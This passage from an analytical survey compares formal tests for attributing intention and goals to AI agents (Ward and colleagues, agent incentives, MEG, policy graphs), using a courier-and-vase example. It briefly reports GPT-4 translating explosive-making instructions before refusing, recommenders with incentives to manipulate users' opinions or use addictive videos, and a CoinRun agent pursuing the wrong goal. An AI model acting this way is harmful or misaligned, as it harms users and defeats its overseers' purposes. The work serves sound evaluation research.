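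The line between knowledge and recklessness depends on how likely the harm is, and the quotient removes this information by dividing by the agency score. A fast drive has a quotient of 1 whether it is certain to break the vase or breaks it with probability 0.8. The robot that passes the vase carelessly once a day, with a risk of 0.01 instead of 0.001, also has a quotient of 1 for each trip. Reporting the reach probability with the quotient would restore the missing information, but it would not show what anyone knew.

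A low probability doesn't always rule out intention, however. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, considers a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb explodes. The bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. Ashton treats a side effect as obliquely intended if either of these probabilities is above a threshold C:

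P(side effect | action) > C

P(side effect | action and intended result) > C

The first probability is only 0.015 here, but the second is 1, because the passengers are certain to die if the man's plan succeeds. He therefore obliquely intends their deaths. His quotient for their deaths is also 1, since planting the bomb makes them as likely as he can, but his agency score is 0.015. By the collision study's rule, there would not be enough evidence for a verdict. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss would escape a verdict in the same way, although the law treats a hit as directly intended. (For the courier, who is certain to deliver the parcel, both probabilities are 0.8. "Virtual certainty" suggests a C well above that.)

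Ashton's definition of direct intent has the courier problem too. It requires that the agent could have acted differently, could observe or infer the result, and foresaw that its action could cause it. The agent must also either desire the result or meet an "implicit aim" clause, which requires only that, by the agent's estimate, some other available action was less likely to cause the result. The long corridor is less likely to break the vase than either drive, so under this definition a courier who knows the risks directly intends the breakage whether they choose the fast drive or the slow one, which has a quotient of 0.14.

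Ashton defends the clause as reflecting how courts infer intent when they can't observe it directly. If someone aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, we can conclude without a confession that they meant harm. That inference is reasonable when the act has no other plausible purpose, but a fast delivery has an obvious purpose other than harm. Ashton sees a related danger in using the clause to constrain an agent's planning, since a very safe autonomous vehicle might never leave the garage.

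In 1960, English judges held in *DPP v Smith* that a person intended the natural consequences of an act if a reasonable person would have foreseen them. This test was objective, like a quotient calculated in the investigator's model. English law soon abandoned it because, as Ashton reports, it brought intention too close to gross negligence and blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

An investigator may have to look outside the machine for the relevant knowledge. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Ashton also discusses, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange left almost no orders in the market, and a trading program sold at about 250 times the going rate. Its programmer had set this price nine months earlier as a fallback for a market without data. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether the company that ran the program had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. Because the program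 was deterministic, the court asked what the programmer had known when he wrote it, and found no proof that he expected only mistaken buyers to accept the price. If he had set the price as a trap, the program would have had the same policy.

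## Tests that ask for an agent's reasons

The courier and the vandal send their robots along the same route for different reasons, which we can tell apart by asking what would make each of them change it. Ward and colleagues use this question to define intention, building on a definition that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018. Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were certain to cause the same outcome.

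Suppose the long corridor broke the vase in every case where the fast drive would have broken it. The vandal, who cares only about the breakage, would no longer have a reason to go short, so he intends the breakage. The courier would still prefer the short trip because it takes 5 minutes rather than 8, so she does not intend the breakage. If instead the long trip also took 5 minutes, she would lose her reason to go short, so she intends the quick arrival.

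### The definition in three steps

This first version fails for agents with more than one reason. The vandal would give up 20 minutes for a broken vase, so the fast drive is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 minutes to him. If taking the long corridor broke the vase just as often, it would be worth only 0.8 × 20 − 8 = 8 minutes, so the first version implies that he doesn't intend the breakage.

The second version therefore allows a set of outcomes to make the other action as good as the chosen one, as long as no smaller set would do. Guaranteeing both the breakage and the five-minute arrival raises the long corridor's value to 11. Guaranteeing the arrival alone gives only 0.1 × 20 − 5 = −3, so the vandal intends both. For the courier, guaranteeing the arrival alone is enough, so the courier does not intend the breakage. The same rule excludes the newsletter from Alice's reasons for giving to charity.

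The third version deals with luck. A *setting* fixes everything that chance would otherwise decide. Suppose the courier's trip has ten equally likely settings. The fast drive breaks the vase in settings 1 to 8, the slow drive in 1 and 2, and the long corridor only in 1. For the vandal who ignores time, the long corridor becomes as good as the fast drive if it also breaks the vase in settings 2 to 8. Setting 1 doesn't need to be added, because the long corridor already breaks the vase there. He therefore breaks the vase intentionally in settings 2 to 8 but not in setting 1.

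In the full definition, an agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if there is an alternative policy π̂ in the comparison set, a set of outcomes Y that includes this one, and a set of settings W that includes this setting, such that

average utility of π ≤ average utility of π̂, with Y fixed in the settings W as π would have left it

and no smaller choice of Y or W would do. The averages come from the agent's own beliefs, so whoever applies the definition has to know what the agent believes as well as what it values.

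Tests that ask for an agent's reasons also need more information than an MDP provides. The courier model gives the risks of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, but not whether the settings that are unlucky on one route are also unlucky on another. If luck on the two routes were independent, the fast drive would break the vase and the long corridor wouldn't in 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of settings, instead of 0.7. Ward and colleagues therefore use structural causal models, which specify the result of every action in every setting.

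### Where the definition helps and where it strains

The definition gives the right answer in several cases where the intention quotient fails. For the vandal who sent his robot slowly past a speed camera, the slow drive was worth −5 and the long corridor −6. If the long corridor broke the vase whenever the slow drive would have, it would be worth 0.2 × 20 − 8 = −4. This is better than −5, so under the definition he intends the breakage. The robot that puts its parcel down at random on the hall table intends nothing about the vase, because every other choice is already as good without any guarantee about the vase.

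Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own definition can misidentify what an agent intends when the agent's best result depends on luck. As Ward and colleagues restate it, an agent intends to bring about a result only if no other possible result of its policy would be better for it. For example, a video recommender might do best when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. By this older definition, the recommender intends only the viewing by sleeping users, and not the viewing it achieves with addictive videos. The newer definition counts the viewing achieved with addictive videos as intended and the viewing by sleeping users as unintended.

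Ward and colleagues also prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. So intention requires the agent to believe it has control, but not to actually have it. This fits Sue, who thinks her rain dance would work, and the vandal who doesn't know about Black's override. But if the vandal learned of the override, he would know that every order gives the same 0.8 chance of a broken vase. No order would be better than another, so by the definition he would no longer intend to break the vase, even if he gave the same order with the same hope. Some readers will take that result as a counterexample to the definition.

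A more practical difficulty is that even a very small preference can make an outcome count as intended. Suppose the courier would get a faint pleasure from a broken vase, worth a hundredth of a minute. A five-minute trip by the long corridor would then be slightly worse for her than the fast drive, because it breaks fewer vases. The smallest set of outcomes that would make up the difference includes the breakage, so by this test she intends it, although she would have driven fast without that pleasure. Most people would call the breakage a welcome side effect. An investigator could avoid the verdict by also reporting how much of the agent's preference depends on the outcome.

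### Watching how the agent adapts

A trained system's beliefs and values are hard to determine, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test. Somebody fixes the outcome in advance and observes whether the agent changes its policy, rather than comparing utilities. If the policy changes, and fixing fewer outcomes would not have changed it, the agent behaviourally intends the outcome. This requires no knowledge of the agent's goals, but someone must be able to alter the environment and observe the agent's response.

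The two versions agree under two conditions. The agent must follow a best policy after every possible change to its environment, and it must keep to its present policy only where that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The first condition excludes agents that adapt badly, such as a clumsy agent that may fail to change course when its goal has moved, or an erratic one that may change course for no reason. The second condition matters for ties. If taking the long corridor broke the vase exactly as often as the fast drive, the vandal would have no reason to take the short route, but he might still take it out of habit.

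Ward and colleagues apply this version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this game, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. By the behavioural definition, getting the coin was not enough of a reason by itself for the agent's behaviour. Another agent had trained on levels with coins in many places. It went for the coin wherever it was and stopped heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin. On the standard level, the two agents would have looked much the same. (A complete test would also have fixed every combination of the coin with other outcomes, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible.)

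### Moving the vase

The same experiment works for the courier and the vandal. If we move the vase to the long corridor, where it breaks with probability 0.8, and keep the travel times the same, the short corridor becomes harmless at either speed. With a penalty of 1 per minute and v for a broken vase, the expected penalty is 5 for the fast drive, 9 for the slow drive and 8 + 0.8v for the long corridor.

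| Owner | Cost of a broken vase, v | Route before the move | Cost of the long corridor after the move | Route after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | −20 | Short, fast | −8 | Long |
| Indifferent courier | 0 | Short, fast | 8 | Short, fast |
| Fairly careful courier | 4 | Short, fast | 11.2 | Short, fast |
| Slightly more careful courier | 5 | Long | 12 | Short, fast |

The vandal's robot follows the vase, while the most careful courier's robot avoids it. A change of route therefore shows that the owner cares about the vase, and the direction of the change shows whether the owner wants it broken or intact. This test doesn't distinguish the fairly careful courier from the indifferent one. To tell them apart, an investigator could put the vase back and shorten the long trip to 7 minutes. The fairly careful courier would then switch to the long corridor, because its cost would be 7.4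 instead of 8.2, while the indifferent courier would keep the same route.

Moving the vase exposes a vandal only if he values breaking it at more than 3.75 minutes, because the long corridor takes 3 minutes longer and gives him a 0.8 probability of breaking it. A more literal test of the definition would leave the vase where it was and make breakage certain in the long corridor as well. That test would be weaker, because taking the long corridor would only raise the probability of breakage from 0.8 to 1, so the vandal would switch only if he valued the breakage at more than 15 minutes.

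Changing only the state of the road does not have this effect. If a wet floor raised the risk of the slow drive from 0.2 to 0.5, the agency score in the short corridor would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, but both robots would still drive fast. The collision study likewise varied circumstances that change the car's control but not its reason for driving as it does. Such a change distinguishes two agents only if it happens to make them act differently. To run a test like the one with the moved vase, the study would have had to move the pedestrian and let the car drive again, to see whether it headed for her new position.

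The result also depends on whether the experiment tests the robot or its owner. An owner can choose a new policy after the vase is moved, but a trained robot can respond only if it perceives where the vase is. If the vase always stood in the short corridor during training, the vandal's robot may have learned to go there, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. It would then fail to follow the vase. That failure would be good evidence about what the robot pursues, but it would not clear the vandal who trained it.

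### Guarantees written into a prompt

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, by telling it in the prompt that some outcome was guaranteed. In one exchange, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added to the prompt that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They count this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

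In a game, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user had mentioned a banana. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting at bananas, so "apple" was not an outcome it intended. GPT-4 was then told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it, as expected of an agent that intends "monkey" as a means to "banana".

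The test gave a worse result in another exchange, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

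A control prompt could mention C-4 without claiming that the user already knew how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that prompt too, the mention of C-4, rather than the guarantee, would explain the change. The other exchanges need similar controls and many repetitions, because a language model's answer can change with small differences in wording. As they stand, the exchanges illustrate how to run the test but provide little evidence of how often it gives the right answer.

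### Incentives to control and to affect

Designers often want to know what an agent will try to influence before they build it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) study this in *Agent Incentives* using *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose arrows show how a decision affects other variables and how these affect the agent's utility. In one of their examples, a recommender chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the recommender may have an incentive to change those opinions.

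An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if, under a best policy, its utility would change if that variable alone took the value another decision would have given it. To test this for the vase, we keep the five minutes of the fast drive but give the vase the outcome it would have had in the long corridor. The chance of breakage falls from 0.8 to 0.1. This changes the vandal's utility but not the indifferent courier's, so only the vandal has the incentive.

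But the fairly careful courier also has an instrumental control incentive, because her cost would fall from 8.2 to 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4. She would prefer an intact vase and the vandal a broken one, but the incentive depends only on whether the change would matter, so, like the agency score, it does not distinguish an outcome from its opposite. Ward and colleagues' definition does, because it depends on whether the breakage that actually follows from the policy is part of the reason for choosing that policy.

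The incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility. Ward and colleagues prove that their notion of intention has the same requirement. Even when the path exists, only some models with that diagram contain the incentive or the intention, so a diagram can rule out an intention but can't confirm it. Whoever draws the diagram also has to know already whether an arrow runs from the vase to the owner's utility, which is what an investigator would want to find out.

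The requirement that the decision can influence the variable rules out changes that would benefit the agent but that it cannot cause. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, note that an earlier concept, the intervention incentive, covered everything an agent would benefit from changing. Under that concept, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if no move could bring that about, and the vandal would have an incentive for an earthquake. Carey and colleagues call their narrower concept a "control incentive", and the word "instrumental" came later.

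*Impact incentives* are broader in another way, because they cover an agent's tendency to influence something whether the influence serves its goal or is only a side effect. Both the vandal and the indifferent courier have an impact incentive on the vase, since the best policy for each puts it at risk. Someone who wants to protect vases should look for impact incentives, because the courier breaks as many as the vandal. Instrumental incentives are more relevant to questions about intention.

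Records of behaviour may not be enough to find either. Everitt, Fox and colleagues report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that one can infer some incentives only from a causal model.

### Goal-directedness compared with chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) correct for random choice with *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions if we assume that it pursues a goal than if we assume that it acts at random.

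The calculation starts with a goal, written as a utility function. For every level of success at that goal, it takes the most random policy that achieves this level. With a single decision, these policies choose each action a with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of a)

If β is 0, the policy chooses at random. A large positive β makes it choose the best action almost every time, and a large negative β the worst. If π_β(a) is the probability that such a policy gives to action a, and n is the number of actions, then

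MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

where the average is over the actions that the agent takes and the logarithms are natural. MacDermott and colleagues' example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always goes to the cheese, its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

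At the hall table, where nine of the ten places are dangerous, the robot that chooses at random has a MEG of 0, because assuming that it wants to break the vase doesn't help predict its choices better than chance. A vandal's robot that always picks one of the nine dangerous places at random has a MEG of log(10/9), or about 0.105, which is low because the vase is easy to break there. Over 22 tables, this adds up to about 2.3, the logarithm of 10. That matches the 22 broken vases needed to favour the vandal's robot by a factor of ten.

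A robot that always uses the one safe place has a MEG of 2.3 at a single table, even if the goal under study is to *break* the vase. The measure treats consistent failure at a goal as no less purposeful than consistent success. As a remedy, MacDermott and colleagues mention making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance.

MEG does not separate goals that lead to the same behaviour. If we treat the trip as a single choice among the fast drive, the slow drive and the long corridor, the maximum score is log 3, or 1.10. The fast drive is the best choice both for breaking the vase and for saving time, so a robot that takes it scores 1.10 for each goal, whichever goal it has. The two scores differ if somebody moves the vase. The table uses the version of MEG that allows negative scores.

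| Situation and choice | MEG for breaking the vase | MEG for saving time |
|---|---|---|
| Vase in the short corridor, either robot drives fast | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Vase in the long corridor, vandal's robot takes the long corridor | 1.10 | −0.09 |
| Vase in the long corridor, courier's robot drives fast down the short one | −0.41 | 1.10 |

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might distinguish true goals from goals that are merely correlated with them, and leave this to future work. This works in the courier example, but it is moving the vase that distinguishes the goals, and MEG only quantifies the result.

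Their experiments contain a similar confusion of goals. An agent crosses a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares from one top corner to the other, with a cliff along the top row. They enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and calculated the MEG of an optimal policy each time. Measured against the true goal, MEG fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. When the program could search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, MEG stayed between 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than its true one predicted its behaviour better.

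Random mistakes lowered the score quickly. The score for the true goal was 2.4 when the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time, and close to 0 when it did so 60 per cent of the time. One probable reason is that the model assigns a lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, while an agent that moves at random is as likely to step off a cliff as to waste a turn.

The score also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the possible goals. If these include the agent's own actions, every agent that behaves consistently gets the highest possible score, because its "goal" can be to do just what it does. If the investigator leaves out the vase, a robot whose only goal concerns the vase may show little sign of having a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence rather than as evidence that the agent has no goal.

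### Behaviour alone

Other researchers try to do without experiments. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, watch an agent and record how often it takes each action in each state and what happens next. A human observer then proposes a "desire", such as delivering a dish of soup. The researchers define the agent's intention to fulfil this desire as the probability that it will do so from its current state. The observer attributes the intention to the agent only if this probability reaches a chosen commitment threshold.

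They tested the method on pairs of trained agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. In one state, an agent held a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. From there it served the soup with probability 0.505, and otherwise it often left the serving to its partner. Because 0.505 is just over the threshold of 0.5, the method attributed an intention to serve. A higher threshold makes attributions more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

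This score is the same as the reach probability. It is 0.8 for a broken vase with either owner, so at a threshold of 0.5 the courier's robot is assigned the same intention as the vandal's. The score isn't compared with H and L, so an agent also gets credit for outcomes it could not have avoided. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues want explanations that help people predict what an agent will do, and they accept that an attribution may not be strictly correct. For that purpose, 0.8 is the right score for both robots because each is equally likely to break the vase.

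Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, don't ask the observer to name a goal at all. They describe intentional action by five features that an observer could measure from a record of actions and events:

- *Conflict*: the surroundings leave the next action fairly uncertain.
- *Control*: the agent carries on despite cues that made its action less likely.
- *Memory*: its past actions carry information about the next one.
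- *Endogeny*: no single event predicts what it will do.
- *Complexity*: several events together predict its action better than they do separately, as when an agent acts only if exactly one of two lights is on.

None of the five is sufficient by itself. For example, an agent that rolls a die also has high conflict. Pandžić and colleagues expect agents that plan with a model of their environment to score higher than simple reflex agents on all five, but they have not yet tested this. They say they ask how an agent acts instead of why.

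The courier's and the vandal's robots would have identical scores because they produce identical records. Both would also look like reflex agents, because a robot that drives fast on every trip leaves no uncertainty about its next action, so the measures of conflict and memory are both 0. The measures might eventually help show whether a system forms intentions at all, but they can't show what it intends.

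### The tests compared

| Test | What it needs to know | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons-based definition | The agent's beliefs, values and alternatives, and the result of each action in each setting | Which outcomes were among the agent's reasons | How to learn the beliefs and values, and how strong a reason must be |
| Behavioural version | How the agent responds when somebody fixes an outcome | The same, if the agent adapts optimally | Whether the outcome or something else in the change caused the response |
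| Moved vase | How the agent responds when the target moves and the other costs stay the same | Whether it seeks the target, avoids it or does neither | Weak preferences, and the owner's aims if the robot can't adapt |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's utility and a causal model | Whether influencing the outcome matters to an optimal agent | Which way the agent wants the outcome to go |
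| Impact incentive | The agent's utility and a causal model | Whether an optimal agent tends to affect the outcome | Whether the effect is a means or a side effect |
| MEG | The policy or a set of runs, access to the environment, and candidate goals | How much better a goal predicts the behaviour than chance does | Which of several goals with the same best policy the agent has |
| Policy graph | Records of behaviour and a goal proposed by an observer | How likely the agent is to fulfil that goal | Whether the agent acts for the sake of it |
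| Five information measures | Records of actions and events | Nothing yet, as they are untested | What the agent intends |
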